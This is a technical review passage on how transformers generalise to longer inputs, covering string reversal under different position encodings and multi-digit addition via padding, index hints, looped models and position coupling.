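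The strings used a two-symbol alphabet and were 1 to 40 symbols long in training and 41 to 500 in testing. The researchers appended one empty token to the input for each symbol of the answer. Their transformers were encoder-only, but this layout gives the same distances as before, with the source of the kth symbol of the answer 2k − 1 positions back. The score was the per-token accuracy of each architecture's best run, averaged over all the test lengths.

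A recurrent network with a stack scored 100%, and inspecting its memory showed that it had learned to add and remove symbols as expected. The best transformer scored 62.3%, an ordinary recurrent network 62.0% and an LSTM 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Scores slightly above 60% could come from a weak grasp of the whole task or from mastering only the trained part. Suppose a model gets the first 40 symbols of every answer right and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 99% at length 41 and 54% at length 500, and the average over all test lengths is about 61%. We can't tell from the published averages whether any of the models worked this way. If one did, its exact-match accuracy would have been close to zero a few symbols beyond the training length.

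Delétang and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar positions caused the transformers' failure. They found that the first layer's activations were similar for strings of length 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. Ruoss and colleagues then repeated the test with randomised positions, drawn from 1 to 2,048. A string of 500 symbols and its answer take up 1,000 positions, so the test stayed within that range.

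| Position encoding | Ordinary positions, best run | Randomised positions, best run | Randomised positions, mean of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | – | – |
| Learned absolute | 50.7% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| Sine-wave | 50.6% | 75.6% | 72.9% |
| Rotary | 51.9% | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| ALiBi | 62.3% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Relative | 58.3% | 95.1% | 77.1% |

Randomised positions helped every encoding, though learned absolute positions hardly gained. The 95.1% for relative positions came from an unusually good run, and the average was 77.1%, only two points above ALiBi. Reversal also looks much easier than writing a string twice when only the best runs are compared, since the same encoding reached 75.1% on that task. Its average there was 73.1%, close to its average for reversal.

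The encoder-only model without position encoding scored 52.8% because it could count the symbols in a string but not tell their order. Its best strategy was to write the more common symbol everywhere, which scores about 52.8% on random strings of these lengths. Models with randomised sine-wave positions got the same score when the researchers left the random positions unsorted, which removed the information about order.

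It is hard to say how many strings the best model reversed without a mistake. If it got about the first 300 symbols of each string right and guessed the rest, it would average about 95% and reverse every string correctly at more than half of the test lengths. If it instead got 95.1% of the symbols right at every length, with independent errors, it would reverse only 13% of 41-symbol strings and less than 1% of 100-symbol strings correctly. Delétang and colleagues counted any score of at least 90% as successful generalisation, so the model would pass in both cases.

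### Words instead of bits

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested reversal over a shorter range and with a stricter metric, exact match. They trained 12-layer decoder-only models to reverse lists of up to 20 words and tested them on lists of up to 40. In a second version, the models had to reverse the list and then reverse it again, which restores the original order. Across the copying and reversal tasks as a group, the models without position encoding and those with the T5 encoding ranked highest.

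This result is compatible with the previous experiment, where models without position encoding did little better than guessing. Those models were encoder-only, and only a decoder-only model can infer positions without an encoding. The words also came from a large vocabulary, so few of them repeated, and a model could reverse the list using the words' identities instead of their positions. That method is far less reliable on binary strings.

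Exact match gives no credit for partly correct answers, while per-token accuracy can be high even when every answer contains an error. Under exact match, a model that gets the first 20 words of a 40-word reversal right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none right. Exact-match scores therefore make it hard to tell whether a model failed because the end of the answer involves distances it wasn't trained on.

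### Training on a longer related task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) added longer examples of related tasks instead of changing the positions. Their main task was to reverse a string and switch the case of every letter, which turns fVOBA1fR into rF1abovF. They trained small decoder-only models with rotary encoding on this task at lengths up to 16. When trained on this task alone, the models did not generalise to longer strings.

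The researchers then trained new models on a mixture of this task and two simpler ones, plain reversal and case-switching, both at lengths of up to 32. Some of these models solved the combined task on strings well beyond 16 characters, measured by exact match. Results varied considerably between the five random seeds, although the data were the same. Adding only one of the simpler tasks helped less than adding both, and reversal helped more than case-switching.

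This is a narrower achievement than extending reversal itself. The model has never combined reversal with case-switching on long strings, but plain reversal of 32 characters has already trained all the positions and distances that the combined task needs at that length, up to 63 positions back. This may be why rotary encoding worked better than no encoding in most of these experiments, even though it did poorly at untrained distances in Nevermann and Gros's copying tests.

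Cai and colleagues trained models on copying of up to 16 characters together with reversal of up to 32, but the longer reversal inputs did not teach the models to copy longer strings. Both calculations above suggest why. If a model finds each symbol by its position, copying needs one distance for the whole string, while reversal needs a different distance for every symbol. If it finds symbols by content, the two tasks use different attention heads, at least in the pretrained models that *Born a Transformer* examined.

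Cai and colleagues tested whether related tasks shared attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much accuracy fell on each task. For the string tasks, transfer was stronger at points in training when both tasks depended on the same heads. Similarity between the attention weights did not predict transfer. The combined task also benefited from the two simpler ones when the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM, a pretrained language model with 360 million parameters.

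## Addition with the whole answer predicted at once

People who add on paper start with the units, so they know each carry before they need it. An encoder-only model predicts all the digits of the answer at once, so it can't use earlier answer digits to work out later ones. For each place, it has to find the two corresponding input digits, add them and work out whether there is a carry from the right.

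### Passing carries in parallel

Sabbaghi and colleagues describe a procedure that handles all the places at once. It first adds the two digits in each place. Then, in each round, every place with a total of 10 or more keeps only its last digit and passes a 1 to the place on its left. This repeats until every total is a single digit. Each place has to drop its ten before it adds the incoming 1. The published pseudocode reverses these steps, which would lose the new carry when a 9 receives a 1.

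For 9999 + 1, the procedure takes four rounds:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits added | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum 9999 + 9999 also has four carries but takes only one round. Each of the four places totals 18, so each leaves 8 and carries a 1 at the same time, which gives 19998.

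*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) explains that the number of rounds is one more than the length of the longest carry chain. A carry chain is a run of places where the two digits add up to exactly 9 and through which a carry passes. A place with a sum of 9 sends a carry only when it receives one. A place with a sum of 10 or more always sends a carry, and a place with a sum of 8 or less never does.

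Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, which makes long chains rare in random sums. A model that looks three places to the right can determine the incoming carry for all but about one digit in 1,000. It can therefore score well on average even if it cannot handle long chains. Kim and No demonstrated this with small models that fill in the digits of an answer in order of confidence. They trained and tested the models only on sums with 32-digit operands. One training method produced a model that solved 99.9% of random sums but only 2.6% of sums with chains of at least 28 places.

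If each layer of a transformer performed one round, the number of layers would limit how long a chain it could handle. *ALTA* (2024), which compiles programs into transformers, includes an addition program that moves through the digits one at a time and needs N + 2 layers for N-digit numbers. A model can avoid the rounds by looking to the right of each place for the nearest place whose digits do not add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry into the original place. In 9999 + 1, a single search from each higher place would reach the units.

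### How small trained models add

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer encoder-only models on three-digit addition and examined what each part did. The first layer brought the matching digits together and separated totals below 10 from those of 10 or more. Attention in the second layer determined which places needed a carry, and the small network after it added the carried 1.

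When Kruthoff disabled that last network, digits that needed no carry were right at least 89% of the time. Of the digits that did need one, 86% to 100% came out exactly 1 too low. This is strong evidence that the models carry in a separate step. Even so, they could not add longer numbers until Kruthoff fine-tuned them on longer sums or included a few such sums in training. A model can therefore have a recognisable carry procedure and still fail to generalise to longer numbers.

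A single layer may not be enough for addition, even at the trained length. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) found that one-layer models trained on five-digit addition processed each digit position largely separately. They could handle a simple carry but not one that cascaded through several places.

### From 5 digits to 15

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained encoder-only models to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20. The first number in each training sum came from a fixed set of 5,000, and the second was random. Some models were ordinary transformers, while others applied the same layer a fixed number of times.

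The researchers put pad tokens on the right of each number. With room for three digits, 12 + 39 = 51 becomes 12□ + 39□ = 51□□. This lines up the first digits of the numbers rather than their units. All the models were perfect on five-digit sums, but their accuracy on longer ones varied widely:

| Position encoding | Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | best of four | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
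| Relative | ordinary, smaller | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Relative | ordinary, larger | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| Relative | repeated layer, smaller | 92.1% | 70.6% | 31.2% | 0.1% |
| Relative | repeated layer, larger | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 18.2% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The best models reached three times the training length, but using relative positions was not enough to guarantee this. The larger size helped the models with a repeated layer but hurt the ordinary ones. Another version of relative encoding, which also modifies the queries, usually did worse.

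Jelassi and colleagues tested whether carries caused the failure of absolute positions by removing carries from the task, so that 99 and 35 gave 24. Models with absolute positions still solved only 5.3% of six-digit problems and no ten-digit ones. The five leftmost digits, which were in the places the models had been trained on, were usually right. With relative positions, accuracy at 20 digits was 78%, compared with 21% for ordinary addition, but the carry-free models had ten times as many training numbers.

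Untrained places cannot be the whole problem, because a model with absolute positions solved 73% of ten-digit problems when it only had to give the last two digits of the sum. The last two digits of a ten-digit number are in places that held only padding during training. The researchers suggest that models with absolute positions also perform badly when answers vary in length.

With right-padding, a final carry moves every digit of the answer one place to the right. For example, 535 + 257 gives 792□, while 835 + 257 gives 1092. The model therefore has to work out that carry before it can place any digit correctly. In a model that solved 57% of 20-digit sums, most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, mainly the first or second, rather than being shifted as a whole. Almost all the failures were on sums with at least two carries in a row.

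### Lining up the units

Sabbaghi and colleagues put the pad tokens on the left instead. With room for six digits, 123 + 4095 becomes □□□123 + □□4095. They trained a six-layer encoder-only model on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to five digits, and tested it on numbers padded to widths of up to 50 places.

The model writes its answer at the positions of the plus sign and the second number, so each answer digit is at the same position as the matching digit of the second number. With 50 places per number, the matching digit of the first number is always 51 positions back. The digits that determine the carry are also at fixed distances, starting one position to the right.

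With absolute positions, the model was accurate up to five digits, but its accuracy collapsed at six. With relative positions, accuracy stayed high far beyond the training length, though it fluctuated during training and declined gradually as the numbers got longer. Left-padding probably helps explain why this model handled longer numbers than those of Jelassi and colleagues, but the two studies also differed in their training data. Like Cho and colleagues, Sabbaghi and colleagues used longer sums to choose which saved version of the model to report.

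Accuracy fell abruptly at the full 50 digits. In training, at least 45 pad tokens had always separated the plus sign from the second number. A 49-digit second number leaves one pad token in that gap, and a 50-digit one leaves none. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to rely on the gap, which has nothing to do with addition.

Another possible cause is the layout. About half of random 50-digit sums have 51 digits, and the model has to write the extra digit at the position of the plus sign, where the correct output in training had always been a pad token. A width slightly larger than the longest test number should avoid both problems.

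### Shifting short sums with zeros

Another way to train the unused places is to move short sums into them. Sabbaghi and colleagues appended the same number of zeros to both operands, so that 12 + 39 = 51 also appeared as 12000 + 39000 = 51000. They trained a model with absolute positions on all such shifted sums.

The model solved 99.7% of new shifted sums but only 81% of random ten-digit sums. Most of its errors were in the units digit, which it got right 90% of the time, although it could add one-digit numbers. These errors came from the training data, where five-digit numbers were shifted by adding zeros on the right, so every number with more than five digits ended in 0. The model had learned a connection between high places and the units digit that does not hold for ordinary numbers.

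Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that shifting can fail in the simplified attention model they used to compare absolute and relative positions. In the case they analyse, each output depends only on the input at its own place, and each training example has one real value surrounded by zeros. Two distant places never hold real values at the same time, so training never corrects the attention between them. That unwanted attention grows from its random starting value and causes errors when every place is filled.

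### Long carry chains

Relative positions let the model find matching digits, but longer sums also tend to have longer carry chains. When Sabbaghi and colleagues removed carries from the task, the model with relative positions had no difficulty with longer numbers. With carries, its accuracy fell sharply as chains grew longer. The number of carries in a row mattered little when each place produced its own carry, as in 9999 + 9999. These results are compatible with the failures that Jelassi and colleagues observed, because any carry that passes through a place summing to 9 produces at least two carries in a row.

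Two random digits have a 45% chance of producing a carry by themselves and a 10% chance of adding up to 9, so the chance that a sum needs at least three rounds is about 1.4% for five-digit numbers and about 20% for 50-digit numbers. A model that is unreliable on such sums would lose little accuracy at the training length but much more at 50 digits.

Very long chains are uncommon even then. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that 99.8% of random 50-digit sums have cascades of length four or less, which corresponds to at most four rounds. Five-digit sums can need up to five rounds, so short training examples can in principle cover nearly everything a long random sum requires. In practice, though, only four or five of every 100,000 random five-digit sums should need all five rounds.

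The researchers therefore trained models on three sets of 100,000 short sums. The first was random, the balanced set had equal numbers of sums for each cascade length, and the mixed set was half random and half balanced. On 40-digit sums, models trained on more long cascades were more accurate on difficult cases, including cascades longer than any in training. The mixed set gave the best results at most cascade lengths, although it had only about 8,000 sums with the longest cascades, compared with about 16,000 in the balanced set. The model apparently learns which digits belong together with the help of easy sums, and learns to carry from hard ones.

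### Repeating layers for longer sums

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained such models on binary addition. Their block had three layers, and they ran it once for each digit in an operand. Each loop received the original input again, so the digits remained available throughout.

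The model uses causal attention, as in a decoder-only model, and no position encoding, but it predicts the whole answer after the last loop. The two operands have the same number of digits, written in the usual order. For the binary sum 10 + 11 = 101, the input is `10+11>###`, where > marks the end of the question and # is filler. The researchers keep a leading zero when there is no final carry, so the answer always has one more digit than each operand.

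Fan and colleagues first showed that a repeated program can solve the task. At each step, the program compares the two bits in every place. If they differ, the sum digit before any incoming carry is 1, and if both are 1, they produce a carry into the next place. The sum digits and the carries become the two numbers for the next step. This is the parallel carry procedure in binary, and it needs n + 1 steps for n digits. Binary addition tests this procedure hard because half of all pairs of bits pass on an incoming carry, compared with a tenth of pairs of decimal digits.

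The training data do not contain these intermediate steps. The model must answer an eight-digit sum correctly after eight loops and a nine-digit sum after nine, using the same block in every loop. This encourages it to learn a step it can repeat. Training began with the shortest sums and gradually added longer ones, up to 19 digits.

Averaged over five runs, the looped models were still almost perfect about ten digits beyond the training length. Ordinary models that wrote the answer one token at a time failed at that length, even though they had 20 times as many layers as the looped block. Running the block a fixed 20 times while writing one token at a time helped, but not as much. The looped models also copied binary strings almost perfectly about ten symbols beyond the training length and computed parity almost perfectly on more than 40 bits.

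Extra loops extend a model's range only up to a point. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the same design on other tasks, including one that starts from an entity and follows a list of relations. The model kept the current entity at one position and moved through the list one relation per loop. It continued to do this beyond the trained length of 12 tokens, but on much longer inputs both the stored entity and the signal marking the model's progress deteriorated. The model rarely corrected its mistakes, so they accumulated. Addition may fail differently, because many of its carries do not depend on earlier ones.

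### Information supplied in advance

Each of these models learns from short sums and from information about the task that the researchers supply through the layout or the number of steps.

| | Jelassi and colleagues | Sabbaghi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space for the numbers | fixed width, chosen for the longest test | fixed width, chosen for the longest test | grows with the sum |
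| Alignment | first digits lined up | units lined up | operands of equal length |
| Depth of computation | fixed | fixed | one loop per digit |

Researchers can also supply the alignment without a rigid layout. In another experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues placed up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the numbers. Their model generalised about as well as before, but only because they based the relative positions on each digit's place value. This required a program to identify the digits and their places before the model received the input.

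Fan and colleagues avoid the alignment problem by using operands of equal length, so their results do not show that the model could add 57 and 948. In their main tests, as in training, they also supply the number of loops, which indicates the size of the sum. They also tried stopping at the loop where the model was most confident, without using the correct answer. This worked nearly as well for addition, because the prediction usually stayed the same for some time after the model had solved the sum.

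Tying the number of loops so closely to the length can make training unreliable. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* used the same design for binary addition and found that some runs generalised far beyond the training length while others failed soon after it. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points between runs, even when a model got credit for a correct answer at any loop up to slightly more than the number of digits. Varying the number of training loops by up to five in either direction made the runs more consistent and improved typical accuracy on long sums. Varying it by up to ten also made the runs more consistent, but accuracy fell again.

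## Addition written one digit at a time

A decoder-only model writes its answer one digit at a time and can use the digits it has already written. Zhou, Alon and colleagues divide each step into finding the two digits with the right place value and adding them with any carry. They expect the adding to be easier because two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 make only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and short sums contain all of them. Finding the digits is harder because longer sums put them at positions and distances that are new to the model.

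The model also has to compute whether there is a carry. How hard that is depends on which end of the answer it writes first.

### Units first or leading digit first

In 381 + 619 = 1000, a carry starts in the units and passes through every other place:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits added | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

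To add 381 + 619 = 1000, a model that writes the leading digit first has to begin with the 1. This digit depends on the units, since 381 + 618 is only 999. Before writing anything, the model has to check that the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9 and that the units add up to at least 10. In a sum of this kind with two 50-digit numbers, the first digit depends on all 50 pairs of digits.

The digits after it are easier. The 1 means there was a carry out of the hundreds column. The two digits in that column add up to 9, so there must also have been a carry into it, which makes the hundreds digit of the answer 0. The same reasoning gives the tens digit.

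In reversed format, the model writes 0, 0, 0, 1, and each carry follows from the place it has just completed. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues include the rule in a short program for addition:

- if the two digits in the previous place add up to 10 or more, there is a carry;
- if they add up to 9 and the answer digit there is 0, there is a carry, because without an incoming carry that digit would be 9;
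- otherwise there is no carry.

However long the numbers are, each step therefore needs only five digits: the current pair, the previous pair and the answer digit just written. A chain through 50 places uses the second case 49 times in a row, but even short training sums contain many examples of that case. In random sums, about one place in 20 adds up to 9 and receives a carry.

### Index hints

Reversing the answer does not tell the model where the matching digits are. Without further help, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' models did no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training. The researchers attribute this to the task requiring exact calculations with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They give the same explanation for failures at copying two-symbol strings.

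They therefore added index hints, which are marker symbols placed before the digits. Digits with the same place value get the same marker. With a leading zero to make room for a final carry, the example becomes:

`a0b3c8d1+a0b6c1d9=d0c0b0a1`

After the equals sign, the model writes d, the last marker in the input. It finds the digits after d in both numbers, 1 and 9, and writes 0. Next it writes c, the marker before d in the fixed order, and finds 8 and 1. The previous pair added to 10, so the model carries 1, which brings this sum to 10 as well, and writes 0 again. It continues through b and stops after completing a, the first marker in the input.

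The hints let the model find a digit by its marker instead of its position. An induction head, the mechanism that copies strings without repeated symbols, can look up a marker and retrieve the digit after it at any distance. The marker for the leading digit is chosen at random in each training example, so a three-digit sum might use a to d in one example and p to s in another. The model thus learns all the markers and their order from short sums.

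### Random sums and long carries

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested hints in both digit orders, using six-layer models with learned absolute positions. They trained 20 models for each training length and tested them on 50-digit sums. Some test sums were random, and others had the longest possible carry chain, like 381 + 619.

Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so the researchers also tried balanced carry sampling in training. For each example, they chose the length of the carry chain uniformly at random, from zero to the length of the number, and then generated a sum with a chain of that length.

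| Training sums | First digit written | Random 50-digit sums | 50-digit sums with the longest carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | units | strong generalisation | most runs perfect once the training length exceeded 40 |
| Random | leading | strong generalisation | none |
| Balanced carries | units | strong generalisation | strong generalisation |
| Balanced carries | leading | strong generalisation | strong generalisation |

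The second row shows that a test on random sums can fail to reveal a shortcut. A model that writes the leading digit first can work out the carry from only the next few digits to the right and still get nearly every random sum right. Both groups of models had the same hints, so the difference on long carries must come from the digit order.

Balanced sampling makes this shortcut fail during training. The chains in the test were still longer than any in training, so the models had learned more than a list of chain lengths. Models can therefore learn to add with the leading digit first, but they need more carefully chosen examples. On training sums of up to 45 digits, the models that wrote the units first reached high accuracy sooner.

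These tests extend the length by only 25%, from 40 digits to 50. The models did worse when the researchers replaced learned absolute positions with rotary encoding.

### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues extended the range by combining reversed format, index hints, the relative encoding FIRE and randomised positions. They trained a six-layer model with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. In the best of ten runs, the model got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right.

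They then changed one component at a time. When they kept the hints but used other position encodings, even the best runs got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Without hints, every encoding failed on longer sums, and the models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even at 40 digits, which is within the training range.

Misaligned digits seem to cause the mistakes. When given 11-digit numbers, models trained on up to 10 digits without hints often summed digits next to the correct ones. The researchers tried writing each pair of matching digits side by side, so that the model did not have to match them across two numbers. This did not help, because the model then put results in places next to the correct ones in the answer. Carries were not the main problem, since errors were about equally common with and without them.

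Even with the hints, all the encodings did better when the units came first. With the leading digit first, FIRE did about as well as rotary encoding did with the units first, but FIRE's accuracy fell beyond 60 digits. The researchers suspect that longer carry chains exceeded what the model could handle.

The effect of the other techniques depended on the position encoding. Randomised positions greatly improved FIRE but worsened KerpleLog, a relative encoding whose penalty grows with the logarithm of the distance. Inserting random spaces slightly helped KerpleLog and rotary encoding, but hurt FIRE and models without position encoding.

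### Differences between runs

The 98% figure is from the best run, and the other runs varied widely. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting parameters. After 10,000 steps, all ten had a training loss close to zero and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. On 100-digit sums, some were almost perfect and two got almost nothing right.

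The order of the training data also affected accuracy on long sums. In a second experiment, the researchers combined three sets of starting parameters with five data orders. Accuracy varied considerably even between models with the same starting parameters, though some starting parameters gave good results with most data orders. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, while performance on short sums stayed the same.

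Results on short sums therefore cannot show which runs will generalise. Someone who wanted a reliable 100-digit adder would have to test the trained models on long sums, the kind of data that training was meant to do without.

Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, made success slightly more likely but did not remove the variation. Dropout at a rate of 20%, which disables random parts of the network during training, severely harmed generalisation. A larger model was no more consistent, and with FIRE it did worse. A model with 5 million parameters reached about 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million.

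At 100 digits, excluding the two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and the positions of these digits were spread fairly evenly over the number. Models with other encodings failed more systematically. They failed to identify where the sum started or ended and stopped too soon.

### Position coupling

Index hints double the length of the input, which can quadruple the computation for attention. The model also has to predict every marker in the answer. Position coupling conveys the same information through the position encoding, so the text needs no markers.

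Cho and colleagues explain the method with 653 + 49 = 702. A program prepares this sum in four steps:

1. It pads the shorter number with a zero, reverses the answer and puts a dollar sign at each end, which gives $653+049=2070$.
2. It picks a random starting number, here 6, and numbers the digits of each operand from left to right. The hundreds get 6, the tens 7 and the units 8.
3. It gives each answer digit the number of the operand digits with the same place value. The extra leading digit of the answer gets the next number down, 5.
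4. It gives the plus and equals signs the next number up, 9, and the dollar signs 0.

| Token | $ | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Each position number has a learned vector, which the model adds to the token's vector. Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and must now write the hundreds digit. Its latest token is numbered 7, so the digits to add are the 6 and the 0 numbered one lower, at 6. To check for a carry, the model looks at the three tokens numbered 7, which are 5, 4 and the answer digit 0. Since 5 + 4 = 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry from the units raised the sum to 10, so 1 is carried to the hundreds. The hundreds digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

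The same rule applies at every step, whatever the length of the sum. If the latest token is numbered n, the digits to add are numbered n − 1 and the information about the carry is numbered n.

The random starting number lets short sums train the position vectors that long sums need. If numbering always started at 1, three-digit sums would train only the first few vectors. With a random start, the same sum might use numbers around 6 in one example and around 150 in another, so every vector gets some training. During testing, the starting number is fixed.

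This also explains why the largest position number limits how long the numbers in a test sum can be. A sum of n-digit numbers uses n + 2 different position numbers: one for each digit place, one for the extra digit of the answer and one for the plus and equals signs. Adding 200-digit numbers therefore takes 202. If the highest trained number is 202, adding 201-digit numbers would need a vector that does not exist. Index hints have a similar limit. Zhou, Alon and colleagues had 102 markers, just enough for 100-digit numbers with a leading zero.

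### What one layer can do

Cho and colleagues prove that a single layer with two attention heads is enough for addition with coupled positions. One head finds the digits to add, and the other finds the three tokens that determine the carry. If each token's vector has d entries, with d at least 21, the construction can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 37 entries allow 1,022 digits.

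To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers examined a one-layer, two-head model trained on sums of up to five digits. When it added six-digit numbers, one head attended mainly to the pair of digits to add, and the other to the three tokens needed for the carry. The model seems to have learned much the same procedure as the one in the proof.

A one-layer model without any position information cannot add reliably in any format. When it predicts the first answer digit, it treats the input as an unordered collection, so it must give the same digit for 12 + 34, 13 + 24 and 21 + 43. The researchers calculate that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

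### From 30 digits to 200

In the main experiment, Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models with four heads on sums of 1 to 30 digits. The median exact match over eight runs stayed above 95% up to 200 digits, the longest sums that the position numbers allowed. Longer training sums extended the range, as they did for Zhou, Alon and colleagues:

| Training length | FIRE with index hints, best run | Position coupling, median run |
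|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits (the limit) |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits (the limit) |

Position coupling generalised much further, even though it was judged by its median run and the other result by its best run, which is an easier standard. However, its figures benefited from using 200-digit sums to choose the saved models.

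They also tested index hints, using their own code because the original was not available. Six-layer models trained on up to 30 digits generalised to no more than 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits and above. That limit is close to the 45 digits that Zhou, Alon and colleagues report for the same training length, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain the gap.

Ordinary absolute positions with a random starting number generalised poorly, so the benefit of coupling comes from giving matching digits the same number.

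With a higher limit, a one-layer model trained on numbers of up to 160 digits did well at adding numbers of up to 500 digits, but training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough for that range. The method also works for other tasks if the designer knows which tokens match. When the researchers coupled each symbol with its copy, one-layer models trained on strings of up to 40 digits copied and reversed strings of up to 300 digits almost perfectly, even though the strings contained repeated digits.

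In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, called Abacus embeddings. They write both operands and the sum with the units first and count digit positions from the start of each number. Units always get the first position, tens the second and so on, so the operands need no padding. The program only has to recognise where each number begins, which is less specific to addition than Cho and colleagues' numbering scheme.

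The Abacus models were trained on sums of up to 20 digits and reached about 99% accuracy at up to 100 digits. The best version also applied the same layers repeatedly and supplied the original input again each time. An ordinary transformer with Abacus embeddings had 92.9% accuracy on sums beyond the training length, and these changes raised it to 99.1%. The changes therefore helped even though the position numbers already matched the digits.

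### Adding many numbers

Adding more than two numbers creates a second kind of length, the number of operands. To find the units digit of a sum of 11 numbers, a model has to combine 11 digits at once, which a model trained on up to ten numbers has never done.

In their later study, Cho and colleagues avoid the problem with a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the full text is:

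`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

The totals are in reversed format, so they read 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each new total is the sum of the previous total and the next operand. The model needs only a fixed number of digits at each step, however many operands there are.

The model still has to find the right two numbers to add, so each token gets two position numbers. The first gives the place value, as before. The second gives the order of the operands and totals, so 057 and the total 000 are both labelled 1, 048 and 750 are labelled 2, and 096 and 501 are labelled 3. To compute the next total, the model adds the operand and the total that have the same second position number.

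The models that generalised best from 10 numbers of 10 digits to 30 numbers of 30 digits had only two layers with two heads each. Their median exact match was at least 90.0% for every combination of length and number of operands. An answer counts as correct only if every running total is right. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% corresponds to about one error in 10,000 tokens if errors are independent.

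The models needed both position coupling and a scratchpad. With position coupling but no scratchpad, they got almost nothing right outside the training range. When the researchers examined a model with FIRE and no scratchpad adding 11 numbers, its attention was directed towards all 11 matching digits at once. With a scratchpad but either FIRE or no position encoding, models failed completely by the time they were adding 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

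A one-layer model with two heads could add more numbers than were in its training examples, but not longer numbers. A one-layer model with four heads could do both, which fits the researchers' proof, which uses one layer and four heads. The researchers otherwise found no clear relationship between model size and accuracy.

### Practice on longer related tasks

Cai and colleagues used their method for reversal to get models to add longer numbers than they were trained on, without special markers. They trained models on sums of up to 16 digits and on related tasks of up to 32 digits. One related task was to add each pair of digits without carrying, and another was to mark where a carry occurs. Models trained only on short sums failed on longer ones, but some trained on both sums and related tasks could add numbers with well over 16 digits.

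Together, these tasks cover both parts of a step. As with reversal, the longer tasks had already trained the model on the distances that the main task needs, so the experiment does not show that a model can find matching digits at new distances.

### Reading numbers place by place

An experiment in *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2026) more completely separates finding the digits from adding them. It used four-layer decoder-only models with rotary encoding, trained on 30,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to 12 digits. The models wrote the answer with the units first.

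Some models also received each operand as a vector from a separate network, which the researchers had trained beforehand and kept fixed. The vector has a slot for each decimal place. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, for example, a program gives it the hundreds and tens slots of both operands. These slots contain four of the five digits used in the carry rule above, and the fifth is the digit the model has just written. The same parameters process the slots for every place.

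| Input | 12 digits | 14 digits | 16 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits as text only | 92.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text and the exact digit in each place | 99.0% | 100% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
| Text and learned slots | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

The learned slots did not clearly improve on the digits themselves. At 20 digits, the scores of 92.5% and 89.0% differ by only seven of the 200 test problems, and each comes from a single run. The gain came from having a program select the right places.

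One variation confirms that the models relied on this information. The researchers replaced the slots with sine and cosine features of each number. The model scored 88.5% at 20 digits when they calculated these features exactly, but 0% when they used ordinary 64-bit decimals, which cannot store the last digits of such long numbers.

Even when given the correct digits at every step, the models got about 10% of 20-digit answers wrong. Adding with a carry may have only a few cases, but a model can still do it less reliably as the answer gets longer.

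### How much the model still has to learn

All of these formats need a program to identify each digit's place value before the model starts. If finding the matching digits is the main difficulty, hints and coupled positions supply much of what the model was supposed to learn.

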